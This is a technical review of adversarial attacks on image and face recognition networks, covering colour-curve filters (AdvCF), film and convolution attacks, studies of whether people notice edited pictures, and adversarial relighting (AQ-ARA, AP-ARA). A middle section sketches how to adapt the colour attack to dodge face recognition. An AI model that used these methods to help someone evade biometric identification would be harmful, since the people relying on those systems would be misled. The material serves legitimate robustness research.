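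2. It computes the gradient of the loss, working backwards through the classifier to the pixels and then through the curves to their parameters.
3. It divides the gradient by its length, multiplies it by a step size *α*, and subtracts the result from the parameters.
4. It clips the parameters, which means that any parameter below 1/*K* or above *ε*/*K* goes back to the nearest limit.
5. It filters the original picture with the new curves, then repeats the process for a set number of rounds and returns a picture that the classifier mislabels, if it has found one.

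The loss comes from an earlier attack by Carlini and Wagner. It has a floor of −*κ*, so the search gains nothing from increasing a wrong label's lead beyond *κ*. Zhao and colleagues found that cross-entropy, the usual measure of a classifier's error, gave similar results.

The gradient in step 2 combines the effects on all the pixels. Raising one parameter gives its piece a larger share of the total rise, which brightens every value above that piece and darkens every value below it. Unlike pixel noise, the attack can't adjust a single spot in the picture, so it has to find a change to the whole channel whose combined effect helps the attack.

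Step 3 moves the parameters with the most influence on the loss furthest, whereas the signed step in FGSM moves every number by the same amount. The length of the whole update is fixed at *α*, which Zhao and colleagues set to 1. With three curves of 64 pieces each, the attack has 192 parameters, and an update spread evenly over them would move each by about 0.07, nearly a third of the permitted range. Parameters can therefore reach their limits within a few rounds.

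Step 5 always returns to the original picture, so the changes don't accumulate from round to round. The final picture is the original photograph with one set of curves applied, and anyone with the 192 numbers can apply the same curves to that photograph.

### From a penalty to fixed limits

The conference version of the attack had no such limits. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *Adversarial Color Enhancement*, presented it under the name ACE. It used the same curve, with parameters between 0 and 1 that had to add up to 1, and minimised

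*f*(F(*x*)) + *λ* · Σᵢ (*θᵢ* − 1/*K*)²

Here *f* is the same loss as above, and the second term penalises changes in each parameter from its starting value. Setting *λ* = 0 produced unrealistic colours, while a large *λ* weakened the attack. Zhao and colleagues chose *λ* = 5 and up to 500 rounds.

ACE thus had the same fault for which its developers later criticised ReColorAdv, because its penalty discouraged large changes but set no limit on them. The November 2020 version replaced the penalty with hard limits but kept the name ACE, which the final version changed to AdvCF.

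The change of method affected the attack's success rates as well as the clarity of its definition. All the success rates below come from tests on the same set of pictures, with Inception-V3 as the white-box target. The last four columns show transfer to other classifiers.

| Version | Largest pixel change, out of 255 | Inception-V3 | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
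| Penalty, *λ* = 5 | 46 | 93.2% | 41.1% | 16.4% | 14.9% | 12.4% |
| Limits, *K* = 32, *ε* = 8 | 77 | 80.0% | 51.8% | 26.6% | 26.7% | 24.0% |
| Limits, *K* = 64, *ε* = 16 | 90 | 88.7% | 57.8% | 37.0% | 30.2% | 29.0% |

The version with limits fools the model it targets less often but transfers much better to other models. It also changes the pictures about twice as much, which probably explains much of the improvement in transfer. The original is still known for poor transfer. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) lists ACE among colour attacks that look more natural "often at the cost of transferability".

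### Results on object classifiers

Zhao and colleagues tested AdvCF on 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures. Raising *ε* made the attack succeed more often and the colours change more strongly. Raising *K* also made it succeed more often, but slowed the search. With 8 pieces instead of 64, the attack took 25 per cent less time and its success rate fell by 15 per cent.

They also replaced the gradient with random guesses at the parameters, within the same limits. Even with ten times as many tries, guessing did much worse, and adding pieces made it worse still. The extra pieces made successful curves harder to find by guessing, but didn't rule any out. Any curve with 8 pieces is also a curve with 64, since each piece can be split into eight equal parts without breaking the limits.

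An explicit space therefore doesn't guarantee that a search will find the worst colour change within it. Testing only random curves would make the classifier seem far safer than it is, and a gradient search can also get stuck. AdvCF's success rates are thus minimum estimates of a classifier's vulnerability within the limits.

The final comparison uses *K* = 64 and *ε* = 16. DDN is a noise attack that keeps the total size of the change small.

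| Attack | Seconds per picture | Inception-V3 (attacked) | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated FGSM | 10 | 100.0% | 30.1% | 34.5% | 36.7% | 33.2% |
| DDN | 10 | 100.0% | 25.9% | 34.8% | 36.4% | 34.6% |
| cAdv | 15 | 93.0% | 58.6% | 31.2% | 30.2% | 34.2% |
| ReColorAdv | 15 | 90.0% | 56.5% | 36.8% | 37.0% | 30.3% |
| ColorFool | 40 | 60.2% | 69.6% | 41.6% | 27.2% | 29.3% |
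| AdvCF | 12 | 88.7% | 62.1% | 35.8% | 29.7% | 30.3% |

The transfer rates are similar because Zhao and colleagues adjusted the strength of the other attacks until they transferred about as well as AdvCF, to compare speed and appearance fairly. The table therefore can't show whether AdvCF transfers better than the other attacks, but it does show that AdvCF is over three times as fast as ColorFool, which searches at random. In a user study, people preferred AdvCF's pictures to ColorFool's, but preferred those of ReColorAdv and cAdv to both.

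AlexNet stands out among the five networks because all four colour attacks fooled it more than half the time, roughly twice as often as the noise attacks did. This result isn't explained by the many errors that AlexNet, the oldest of the five, makes even without an attack. The November 2020 version counted only pictures that both networks labelled the same way before the attack, and AdvCF still fooled AlexNet on 57.8 per cent of them.

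Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. Pictures made to fool AlexNet fooled Inception-V3 15.5 per cent of the time, and those made for the remaining three networks fooled it 16 to 17 per cent of the time. An attacker who could practise only on a simple model would have much less success against a stronger one.

The versions of the attack that imitate the Instagram styles Nashville and Toaster minimise the usual loss plus a small penalty on the difference between the attacked picture and an ordinary filtered copy. The penalty replaces fixed limits, much as in ACE. The classifier labelled 95.1 per cent of the original pictures correctly. Accuracy fell to 86.2 per cent with the ordinary Nashville filter and 87.8 per cent with Toaster, compared with 8.7 and 8.5 per cent under the attacks that imitate them. Most of the damage therefore came from the search for harmful curves near each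 style.

### Scenes, regions and aesthetic scores

Pictures of places were easier to attack than pictures of objects. Zhao and colleagues tested AdvCF on 600 photographs of 60 kinds of privacy-sensitive scene, reasoning that people might filter their pictures before posting them to stop software from working out where they had been. AdvCF fooled the classifier it was made for at least 98 per cent of the time, and other scene classifiers between 38 and 79 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that scenes have more in common with one another than objects do, which lowers the classifier's confidence in its top prediction.

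AdvCF also worked on segmentation networks, which label the regions of a picture and are scored on how well those regions overlap with the true ones. Under a white-box attack, Deeplab-v3 kept about 45 per cent of its original score. PSPNet was more accurate on unaltered pictures but kept about 28 or 31 per cent, depending on its size. Pixel noise tends to break up the predicted regions irregularly, whereas AdvCF made the networks label whole objects as background or as the wrong class.

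The attack did much worse against NIMA, a network that predicts how people would rate a photograph on a scale from 1 to 10. Zhao and colleagues took 1,000 photographs with high ratings and tried to push the predicted score below 5. The Nashville version of the attack succeeded on 25.6 per cent of them and the Toaster version on 39.3 per cent. Pixel noise succeeded every time, even when each pixel value could change by at most 1 out of 255.

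They suggest that NIMA has learned to judge colour and overall style, so an attack that keeps the style attractive can do little to lower its score. The pull towards an attractive style probably also weakens the attack. The November 2020 version used the attack without this pull, and the average score on its 1,000 photographs fell from 6.01 to 4.88, just below the dividing line. Noise lowered it to 3.56, so the colour curve was the weaker attack on this network even without the pull.

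### A coloured film in front of the lens

AdvCF edits an image file, whereas *Adversarial Color Film* (Hu and Shi, 2022) changes the colours before the camera records them, by holding a translucent film in front of the lens. Hu and Shi also abbreviate their attack to AdvCF, but it has no other connection with the work of Zhao and colleagues, so it is better to call it the colour film attack.

Four numbers describe a film: its levels of red, green and blue, and its intensity, which increases as the film becomes less transparent. The search allows 256 levels for each colour and four intensities, or about 67 million films. It uses a genetic algorithm, which starts with random films, tests each on a simulated picture, and combines and randomly alters them to make the next set. In each round, the algorithm also replaces the worst tenth of the films with new random ones. The attack is black-box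 because it needs only the classifier's label and its confidence in the correct label. A search without gradients is practical with four numbers, whereas random guessing worked badly with AdvCF's many parameters.

A film and a colour curve can make some of the same changes to an image. If the film mixes its colour evenly into the picture, each channel's curve is a straight line that is flatter than the diagonal and starts above zero. Dark areas then take on the film's colour and contrast drops, which fits the hazy look that Hu and Shi describe. AdvCF can't produce this change exactly because its curves always leave black as black.

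In simulation, Hu and Shi's attack on the object classifier ResNet-50 succeeded on 95.9 per cent of 1,000 pictures. In a separate test, the success rate rose from 15.8 per cent with a very faint film to 92.4 per cent with the densest. With printed films and a phone camera, the attack succeeded on 80.8 per cent of 26 indoor photographs and 86.7 per cent of 105 outdoor ones. Both samples were small, and the outdoor photographs showed just three kinds of object: black swans, bins and street signs. The printed colours differed slightly from the computed ones. To allow for such differences, the search can average its results over random changes in brightness, position and colour.

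Hu and Shi designed the attack with driverless cars in mind and did not test it on faces. It would be harder to use at a border gate or a police station, where the operator controls the camera and a film would tint the picture of everyone who walked past. The camera's white balance might also remove some of the tint. An attacker could instead colour the light that falls on a printed face. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) does this with a filter that has only three numbers, one to scale each colour channel.

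### Filters that use neighbouring pixels

*Almost for Free* (Warnecke and Rieck, 2026) describes another attack that uses a simple image filter. It uses convolution filters, the kind that photo software uses to blur or sharpen, rather than a rule for changing colours. Such a filter computes a weighted sum of a pixel and its neighbours. A 3 × 3 filter has nine weights for each of the three colour channels, 27 in all.

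Warnecke and Rieck began with an ordinary edge detector, which needs no access to the network, and subtracted its output from the picture. They then trained the filter's weights on a few thousand pictures to maximize a classifier's error, with a penalty on large weights. Training requires white-box access, but the attacker can then apply the same filter to any new picture in a single pass, whereas AdvCF has to run a new search for each picture.

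The trained 3 × 3 filters fooled three ImageNet classifiers 30 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the network. At the strength used for most of the tests, the typical change to a pixel value was about 25 out of 255, and viewers could see some blurring. Filters trained on one network also worked on the others, where they were 69 to 102 per cent as successful as filters trained for those networks. Warnecke and Rieck suggest that 27 numbers are too few to encode the peculiarities of one model. They describe the method as a baseline for judging more complicated attacks, since it doesn't perform as well as the best of them.

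These filters lie outside the colour filter space because their effect on a pixel depends on its neighbours as well as its own colour. They change every pixel alike in an area of even colour, but near an edge they can change two pixels of the same colour differently. The distinction may matter for faces. *Analysis of Adversarial Image Manipulations* (2023) reports tests of ordinary Instagram filters in which smoothing and blurring appeared to harm face recognition more than deeper shadows or stronger colours did. Nobody had optimised those filters to mislead the software, so the tests don't show how much harm the worst colour curve could do. They do suggest that face recognition handles changes in colour alone fairly well.

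### What would change for faces

Zhao and colleagues did not test AdvCF on face recognition. Most of the method would carry over without difficulty. The attacker would replace the classifier's loss with the cosine similarity between the embedding of the filtered photograph and that of another photograph of the same person:

minimise cos(*e*(F(*x*)), *e*(*y*)) over *θ*

Here *e* is the face recognition network, *x* the photograph under attack and *y* the stored photograph. The gradient still passes through the network and the curves, with the same steps and limits. The properties of the curve don't depend on the network, so they stay the same too. For impersonation, *y* would be a photograph of the target, and the attacker would maximise the similarity.

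These success rates do not carry over to face recognition. An object classifier makes an error as soon as any of 999 wrong labels outscores the right one, while dodging requires moving the embedding far enough to cross a threshold. The closest of the four tasks is aesthetic scoring, where the attack also had to push a single score below a fixed line, and where it did worst. The comparison is loose, though, because NIMA resists colour changes by judging colour, whereas a face recogniser would resist them because it is trained to ignore colour. Impersonation looks harder still, since Zhao and colleagues never tried to produce a particular wrong label, on the grounds that colour attacks are bad at it.

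A face crop also limits the effect of many of the parameters. If the red values in a crop all lie between 100 and 230, only about half of the 64 pieces in the red curve contain any pixels. The others can still shift that band of values up or down, or compress it, but they can't change the shape of the curve within it. Zhao and colleagues noted in the conference paper that pictures with a narrow range of colours would need more room for adjustment within that range.

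A steep curve could, however, distort the shading that shows the shape of a face. Two patches of cheek with values of 0.500 and 0.515 differ by about 4 levels out of 255, which few people would notice. If both values fall in a piece of the curve with a slope of 13, the difference grows to about 50 levels, and a gentle gradient becomes a visible edge. It is unknown whether such false contours would move an embedding far.

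Related work on faces has not settled the question. In *On Brightness Agnostic Adversarial Examples Against Face Recognition Systems*, Singh, Momiyama and colleagues (2021) applied nonlinear brightness changes to pictures while computing an attack, but they did this to keep the pixel noise that misled the software working in different light. A test of AdvCF itself would have to measure dodging at a realistic threshold and transfer between face recognition networks. It would also have to check whether the software still finds the face after the filter, since a failed detection is a different error from a failed match.

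Such a test would need stricter limits than *ε* = 16 for the pictures to pass as ordinary portraits. At *ε* = 16, a skin-like pixel with RGB values of 200, 150 and 120 can turn bright blue, because the red curve can lower 200 to about 50 while the blue curve raises 120 to nearly 240. A smaller *ε*, or a penalty that keeps the portrait close to a familiar style, would make such colours less likely but would also leave fewer curves available to the attack.

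## Whether people notice the altered images

Papers on colour attacks describe their pictures as "imperceptible", "realistic" or "non-suspicious". These words cover three separate claims, though papers often use them interchangeably. One is that nobody can see the change, even with the original alongside. Another is that someone who sees only the altered picture takes it for an unmodified photograph. The third is that people find the picture acceptable, for example to post online. Most people find a portrait with a heavy Instagram filter acceptable, although anyone can see the filter. A portrait with slightly warmer colours may pass for an untouched photograph but look plainly different next to the original.

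A researcher can test whether a change is invisible by showing people both versions and asking which one is altered. If they are right only half the time, they are guessing. Testing whether a picture looks unmodified requires showing it alone and mixing in untouched photographs, because people sometimes call those modified too. In the study reported in *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020), 130 people saw attacked pictures one at a time and called those from the paper's own attack "natural and realistic" 80.7 per cent of the time. The comparison included no untouched photographs, so it is unclear how far that figure falls short of the score for ordinary ones.

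### Which recoloured pictures people would share

Zhao and colleagues argue that an attacked picture only has to look unsuspicious on its own, but their user study measured acceptability. They used 222 pictures on which all four colour attacks in their comparison had fooled a black-box classifier. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw each original above two attacked versions and chose the version they would find more acceptable to share on a site such as Facebook. After checking reliability with control questions, Zhao and colleagues kept the answers of 262 of the 346 workers.

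The table lists the six possible pairs of attacks and how often people chose the more popular one.

| More popular attack | Less popular attack | How often people chose the more popular one |
|---|---|---|
| cAdv | ColorFool | 74.0% |
| ReColorAdv | ColorFool | 69.7% |
| cAdv | AdvCF | 68.0% |
| ReColorAdv | AdvCF | 67.1% |
| AdvCF | ColorFool | 60.1% |
| cAdv | ReColorAdv | 55.7% |

AdvCF did better than ColorFool, which often gave unrealistic colours to objects outside its four protected categories, but it lost to ReColorAdv and cAdv about two times in three. ReColorAdv changes brightness more than colour, so its images tend to look just faded. cAdv changes colours in patches, and workers preferred its images to AdvCF's when AdvCF's colours looked wrong for the objects. ReColorAdv did well even though Zhao and colleagues had set its cap on colour changes to 0.18, three times the value in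 the ReColorAdv paper, to match AdvCF's transfer rate.

These percentages only rank the attacks. A worker who disliked both pictures still had to choose one, so AdvCF's 60.1 per cent doesn't mean people found 60.1 per cent of its pictures acceptable. Workers could also see the original, which may have led them to choose the version closer to it.

### SCOOTER: rating pictures one at a time

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, examined whether attacked pictures look unmodified when shown on their own. They tested three colour attacks (the hue shift, cAdv and Natural Color Fool) and three diffusion-model attacks (DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA), but not AdvCF.

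The pictures came from a set of 2,966 ImageNet photographs, from which the researchers had removed any with watermarks, filters or other visible editing. Each attack targeted a ResNet-50 classifier trained to resist pixel noise, and people rated only the pictures that fooled it.

Fazlija and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and paid them £9 an hour for a session of about 18 minutes. They used the site's filters to select fluent English speakers who reported no colour blindness, then tested each participant's colour vision with five images, most of which contained a hidden digit, and ended the session after a single mistake. Some of those who failed were probably inattentive rather than colour-blind, since many never chose "I don't see a digit".

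Participants then received a short lesson on the signs of editing, followed by six pairs of pictures. To continue, they had to pick out the edited picture in at least five pairs. Of the 128 people who started the hue-shift study, 17 failed the colour test, 16 failed the comprehension check and 5 failed the later attention checks. Another 16 left or had technical problems, and 74 remained.

In the main part, each participant rated 106 pictures on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Fifty were untouched, 50 came from a single attack, and six were attention checks, such as a picture with a written instruction to choose a particular answer. Anyone who failed two of the six was excluded. In total, 346 people passed every check and gave 34,600 ratings. (Zhao and colleagues also started with 346 workers, but this is a coincidence.)

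The statistical test matters as much as the screening. An ordinary significance test starts by assuming that there is no difference, so a small or careless study can fail to find one and make an attack look better than it is. Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test, which starts by assuming that the average ratings do differ by more than a set tolerance. An attack passes only if the data rule this out in both directions, which would show that

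−0.2 ≤ μ_real − μ_attacked ≤ 0.2

where μ_real is the average rating of the untouched pictures and μ_attacked that of the attacked ones. To choose the tolerance, the researchers drew millions of random groups of 50 participants from the first three experiments. The average rating of untouched pictures differed from its overall mean by up to about 0.2, so a gap of that size could arise just from who took part.

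| Attack | Participants | Pictures that fooled the classifier | Average rating, untouched | Average rating, attacked | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue shift | 74 | 14.2% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 61 | 30.8% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 61 | 92.2% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 50 | 45.2% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 50 | 8.1% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 50 | 42.8% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 |

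All six attacks failed the equivalence test. Failing doesn't in itself prove that people can tell the pictures apart, but even the smallest gap is more than five times the tolerance. A seventh attack, designed to transfer between classifiers, also failed in a separate study with 50 more people, with a gap of about 1.0.

AdvPP's images came closest to passing as unaltered. The method mostly sharpened edges and distorted backgrounds. It also made people less sure about the untouched pictures, whose average rating dropped to 0.59. Participants spent about eight seconds on each picture in the AdvPP and ACA studies, compared with about six in the others.

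The attacks that fooled the classifier most often tended to look worst. Natural Color Fool had the highest success rate and the lowest rating, while AdvPP had the lowest success rate and the highest rating. The ratings may be too high for the attacks that seldom succeeded, because people saw only the images that fooled the classifier, and those may be the ones that needed the least change.

### Why the verdict on cAdv changed

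cAdv seemed almost undetectable in the paper that introduced it, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*. Workers saw an attacked and an untouched picture together for three seconds, then picked the realistic one. They chose cAdv's picture 47.6 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. cAdv was also the most popular of the four attacks in the study by Zhao and colleagues, but it was nearly the worst of six in SCOOTER.

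Differences between the studies could explain much of this. The classifier in SCOOTER was harder to fool, which probably forced cAdv to make larger changes. SCOOTER's participants could also look at the images for longer, and had just been given a lesson in spotting edits.

That lesson makes SCOOTER a strict test. Participants knew that some pictures were modified and looked for signs of it, which people scrolling through a friend's photographs usually don't do. The instructions also counted social media filters and greyscale as modifications, so an AdvCF portrait in the Nashville style should count as modified even if it looks like thousands of other portraits online. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether people would find such a picture suspicious or unacceptable.

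### Can software replace the human judges?

A SCOOTER study costs about £215 per attack. Fazlija and colleagues tried GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that can analyse images, as a cheaper alternative to human participants. They adapted the participants' instructions for it and had it rate each picture separately on the same scale. Rating a full set of 2,966 pictures cost about five dollars.

GPT-4o rated 96 per cent of the untouched photographs as real. It flagged as modified 89 to 95 per cent of the pictures from the hue shift, cAdv, Natural Color Fool and DiffAttack, but only 61 per cent of ACA's and 29 per cent of AdvPP's. On average, it rated AdvPP's pictures as more likely real than modified, while people rated them as more likely modified. GPT-4o could therefore rule out attacks that leave obvious traces before anyone pays for a human study, but a picture it rated as real might still look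 modified to people. Newer models may do better.

Automatic quality scores were worse at matching people's ratings. One common type, the Fréchet distance, uses a neural network to extract features from two sets of pictures and measures how far apart the sets are. Natural Color Fool had by far the best score (147) even though people rated it lowest, while AdvPP had the worst (1,865) even though people rated it highest. One likely reason is that recolouring leaves most of the shapes and textures intact, and these strongly influence the features. Another is that the Fréchet distance tends to be larger for small sets of pictures, and AdvPP produced only about 240 successful pictures, compared with more than 2,700 for Natural Color Fool.

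Other scores compare each altered picture with its original. Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 of these against the human ratings. The best overall, TOPIQ, had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the ratings for the hue shift, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but −0.06 for cAdv. Part of the difficulty is that these scores measure distance from the original, which the viewer never sees. A white wall turned green is a bigger change than a faint green cast on a face, but the wall can look ordinary while the face looks wrong.

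### Colour and light on faces

All of these ratings come from general photographs, but people are unusually sensitive to skin colour. *Oxygenated-Blood Colour Change Thresholds for Perceived Facial Redness, Health, and Attractiveness* reports that people could tell which of two faces was redder when the colours differed by an average of only 0.67 units in Lab. *You Are What You Eat* reports a threshold of 0.89 units for yellowness.

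Even for skin, people can accept a colour difference they can see. *Skin Colour Does Not Define Ethnicity* cites thresholds from work on artificial skin for facial prostheses. Half of observers could see a difference of about 1.1 units on lighter skin and 1.6 on darker skin, but half still accepted differences of 3.0 and 4.4 units. Raising the red value of a skin-like pixel from 200 to 210, with green at 150 and blue at 120, shifts it by about 4.5 units. Most people would probably notice this change next to the original, but would find it much harder to judge in a single portrait of a stranger, because they don't know the person's complexion or the colour of the light.

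Changes in light seem easier to hide. In *A Visual Representation for Editing Face Images*, Lu, Sunkavalli and colleagues (2016) relit portraits using an estimate of the face's shape, reflectance and original lighting. They showed people each relit portrait beside an unedited one and asked which was unedited. Guessing would give an error rate of 50 per cent.

| Method | Errors, people with editing experience | Errors, crowd workers |
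|---|---|---|
| Small change in light | 39.3% | 48.9% |
| Large change in light | 26.2% | 44.1% |
| Multiplying by the ratio of new to old shading | 3.5% | 10.5% |

The crowd workers performed close to chance even when the lighting changed a lot, while people with editing experience did noticeably better. Adversarial relighting may share the problem shown in the last row, because it builds on the same step. In this study, that step often produced odd-looking skin where the ratio was very large or very small, and people nearly always spotted it. Lu and colleagues got better results by relighting a smooth model of the face and then adding back the fine detail from the photograph.

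The samples were small, with five pairs of pictures for each of the first two rows and two for the last. Relighting software has also improved since 2016, but newer studies often don't test whether people notice the editing. In *SynthLight* (2025), for example, 20 people compared the results of different relighting methods and said which they preferred.

Research on other kinds of scene may help explain why people can fail to notice that a face has been relit. *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?* describes an experiment by Farid and Bravo with computer-generated shapes. People almost always noticed when shadows ran in opposite directions, but did only slightly better than chance with subtler errors. *Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?* also found people fairly insensitive to such errors in photographs. A relit face may therefore go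 unnoticed even if its light doesn't match the background, especially in a tight crop, where there is hardly any background to compare it with.

Professional experience may not help people much in detecting altered faces. In *Psychophysical Evaluation of Human Performance in Detecting Digital Face Image Manipulations*, Nichols, Rathgeb and colleagues (2022) tested 227 people, many of them with experience in biometrics or security, on swapped, morphed and retouched faces. Participants identified the manipulated picture 75 per cent of the time when they saw it beside a genuine one. In another task, they saw one example of each kind and then judged a third picture. Their accuracy fell to 63 per cent, and they mistook 46 per cent of the genuine pictures for manipulated ones. In both tasks, specialised professionals did slightly worse than people with only basic experience. None of the manipulations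 changed light or colour, but retouching, the subtlest of the three, was the hardest to detect.

Nichols and colleagues also found that people generally spotted a manipulation more easily when it lowered the face's ArcFace similarity to the original, though there were many exceptions. Adversarial attacks are designed to break this link by changing the similarity score a lot and the visible face very little. *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021) shows that attacks using pixel noise can become easier to notice as they become more successful. Raising the cap on the noise from 10 to 16 increased one attack's success rate from 76 to 96 per cent, and the share of faces that most viewers correctly judged as altered or unaltered from 47 to 64 per cent.

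## Adversarial relighting: searching for the light that hides an identity

The adversarial relighting attack (ARA) changes the light on a face in a photograph so that face recognition software fails to match it with other photographs of the same person. Zhang and colleagues developed three versions. AQ-ARA, the albedo-quotient-based version (albedo means reflectance), searches for such a light separately for each picture. AP-ARA, the auto-predictive version, uses a network trained to predict the light in one pass. Phy-ARA is an attempt to reproduce the computed light with a real lamp.

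### Relighting by division

A photograph records only the product of reflectance R and shading f(N, L), so it is hard to recover the reflectance alone. Here N is the surface direction and L stands for the nine lighting coefficients. AQ-ARA gets around this by comparing the same face under the old light L and a new light L̂:

I = R × f(N, L)

Î = R × f(N, L̂)

R is the same in both lines because the skin has not changed. Dividing the second line by the first cancels it, and multiplying both sides by I gives the relit picture:

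Î = I × f(N, L̂) / f(N, L)

The software now needs only the original picture, the direction of the surface at each pixel, and the nine numbers for each light.

A simpler light, described by one number, shows how this works. Let the shading be 1 + *b* × *n*, where *n* is the sideways tilt of the surface, from −1 (facing fully to one side) to 1 (facing fully to the other), and *b* sets how lopsided the light is. At *b* = 0, the light is even and the shading is 1 everywhere. Suppose a patch of skin on each cheek has a pixel value of 100, and the patches have tilts of 0.5 and −0.5. Raising *b* to 0.4 changes the shading to 1.2 on one cheek and 0.8 on the other, so the pixels become 120 and 80. A mole with a value of 60 on the brighter cheek becomes 72, which is still 60 per cent of the surrounding skin's value. The division therefore keeps the markings on the skin and changes only the broad pattern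 of light and dark.

Errors in the estimated shading distort dark areas the most. If the true shading of a patch is 0.10 but the software estimates 0.05, the patch comes out twice as bright as it should be under any new light. Brightening a dark patch also amplifies its camera noise. Both effects may have contributed to the odd-looking skin that Lu and colleagues found in pictures relit this way.

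The trick comes from research on making face recognition less sensitive to light. In *The Quotient Image* (2001), Shashua and Riklin-Raviv divided the reflectance of one face by that of another. They assumed all faces have roughly the same shape, so under the same light the shading cancels and leaves a picture that does not depend on the light. They used this picture to recognise people in unfamiliar lighting. They could also show a face in new light, using photographs of as few as two other people. AQ-ARA takes its name from this work, but it cancels the reflectance and keeps the shading.

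### Estimating the shape and the light

AQ-ARA gets the surface directions and the old light by following DPR (deep portrait relighting), a system Zhou, Hadap and colleagues developed in *Deep Single-Image Portrait Relighting* (2019). DPR fits a three-dimensional face model to the photograph and warps the result until 68 landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, line up. A separate network estimates the light. DPR changes only the lightness of each pixel, not its colour, because one cannot tell from a photograph whether a tint comes from the skin or the light.

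DPR uses division only to make training data. Zhou and colleagues relit each of 27,627 portraits under five lights sampled from earlier estimates, producing 138,135 images. They then trained a network to produce a relit portrait directly from a photograph and nine numbers describing the target lighting. A second network, trained to tell generated patches from real ones, helped make the results look more like real photographs.

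When the estimated shape didn't quite fit the face, division left ghostly edges on the nose and false highlights at the corners of the mouth. The trained network avoided both flaws in the examples that Zhou and colleagues show. AP-ARA builds on this network. AQ-ARA uses division, so its pictures may contain such flaws.

### The search for a harmful light

AQ-ARA looks for the new light L′ that makes the relit picture least similar to the original:

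minimise cos(*e*(I × f(N, L′) / f(N, L)), *e*(I)) over L′

subject to |L′ᵢ − Lᵢ| ≤ *ε* for each of the nine coefficients

Here *e* is the face recognition network. The attacker needs white-box access to it but doesn't need the photograph stored in the system, because the search compares the relit picture with the original.

The search is the iterated form of FGSM, with ten steps of *ε*/10 for each coefficient. If *ε* is 0.4, each step is 0.04, and a coefficient reaches the 0.4 cap only if all ten steps go in the same direction. At the first step, the relit picture and the original are still identical, so their similarity is at its maximum of 1 and the gradient is zero. Rounding errors or a small random push are enough to start the search.

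In 2019, Liu and colleagues optimised spherical harmonic lighting coefficients to attack neural networks, according to *RenderBender* (2024), a survey of attacks that use rendering software. Zhang and colleagues later applied the idea to face recognition.

AQ-ARA has nine parameters with a fixed limit on each, so it has the kind of explicit space that Zhao and colleagues wanted for colour curves. But the limits do not guarantee a light that could exist. In the one-number example, a surface with a tilt of −0.8 would have a shading of −0.2 at *b* = 1.5, and no lamp can shine a negative amount of light. Limiting how far each of the nine coefficients moves does not rule out the same problem.

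The cap also applies to overall brightness. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026), which uses DPR for a different purpose, fixes two of the nine coefficients, one of them at 1, to avoid badly lit pictures. If the uniform part of the light starts near 1, a cap of 0.8 lets AQ-ARA remove four fifths of it. Some of the attack's success at high *ε* may therefore come from making faces very dark or very bright rather than from the choice of light direction.

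Zhang and colleagues tested only dodging. The nine numbers that describe the light are probably too few for impersonation. Varying them within the cap can move a face's embedding over a surface of at most nine dimensions, in a space that commonly has 512. Parts of that surface may easily be far from the embeddings of the person's own photographs, but it would pass close to the embedding of one chosen stranger only by luck.

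### AP-ARA: predicting the light in one pass

AQ-ARA has to run a new search for every picture. AP-ARA avoids this with three networks in a row:

1. The first estimates the light in the photograph. It also produces two internal summaries, one of the face and one of the light.
2. The second converts the summary of the light into one for a harmful light.
3. The third combines the harmful light with the summary of the face and draws the relit picture.

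The second network comes in two forms. The static form applies the same learned rule to every face. The dynamic form adds a layer whose weights depend on the summary of the face, so it can make different changes for different people.

Zhang and colleagues train the networks in two stages. In the first stage, the first and third networks learn ordinary relighting from pairs of pictures that show the same portrait under two known lights. They have to work out the first light and redraw the portrait under the second. In the second stage, Zhang and colleagues keep these two networks fixed and train only the one between them, by minimising

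cos(*e*(Î), *e*(I)) + (1/*N*) Σ |Î − I|

where *N* is the number of pixels. The first term is the similarity that the attack tries to lower. The second is the average change to a pixel, and it discourages large changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a new light changes them by 0.1 on average, that light lowers the total only if it reduces the similarity by more than 0.1.

AP-ARA uses a penalty instead of a limit, like ACE, the first version of AdvCF. Its advantage is that the attacker needs white-box access to the face recognition system only during training. The trained networks can relight new photographs without using that system.

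### Random light and worst-case light

Zhang and colleagues tested the attacks on two public collections of face photographs, with test sets of 1,000 people from CelebA and 500 from VGGFace2. They used 16 pictures of each person, relit eight of them, and compared every relit picture with every untouched one. For VGGFace2, this makes 4,000 relit pictures, 4,000 untouched ones and 16 million comparisons, 32,000 of them between pictures of the same person.

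They report the results as AUC, the area under the curve of true against false matches over all thresholds. This equals the probability that a randomly chosen pair of pictures of the same person scores higher than a randomly chosen pair of pictures of different people. An AUC of 1 means the same-person pair always scores higher, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues also relit the pictures at random, changing each coefficient by an amount drawn uniformly from −*ε* to *ε*. The table shows the AUC of FaceNet, the network AQ-ARA had access to.

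| Cap *ε* | CelebA, random light | CelebA, AQ-ARA | VGGFace2, random light | VGGFace2, AQ-ARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relighting | 0.9965 | 0.9965 | 0.9736 | 0.9736 |
| 0.1 | 0.9962 | 0.9946 | 0.9727 | 0.9687 |
| 0.2 | 0.9953 | 0.9841 | 0.9709 | 0.9533 |
| 0.4 | 0.9928 | 0.8952 | 0.9634 | 0.8339 |
| 0.8 | 0.9506 | 0.7245 | 0.9116 | 0.6789 |

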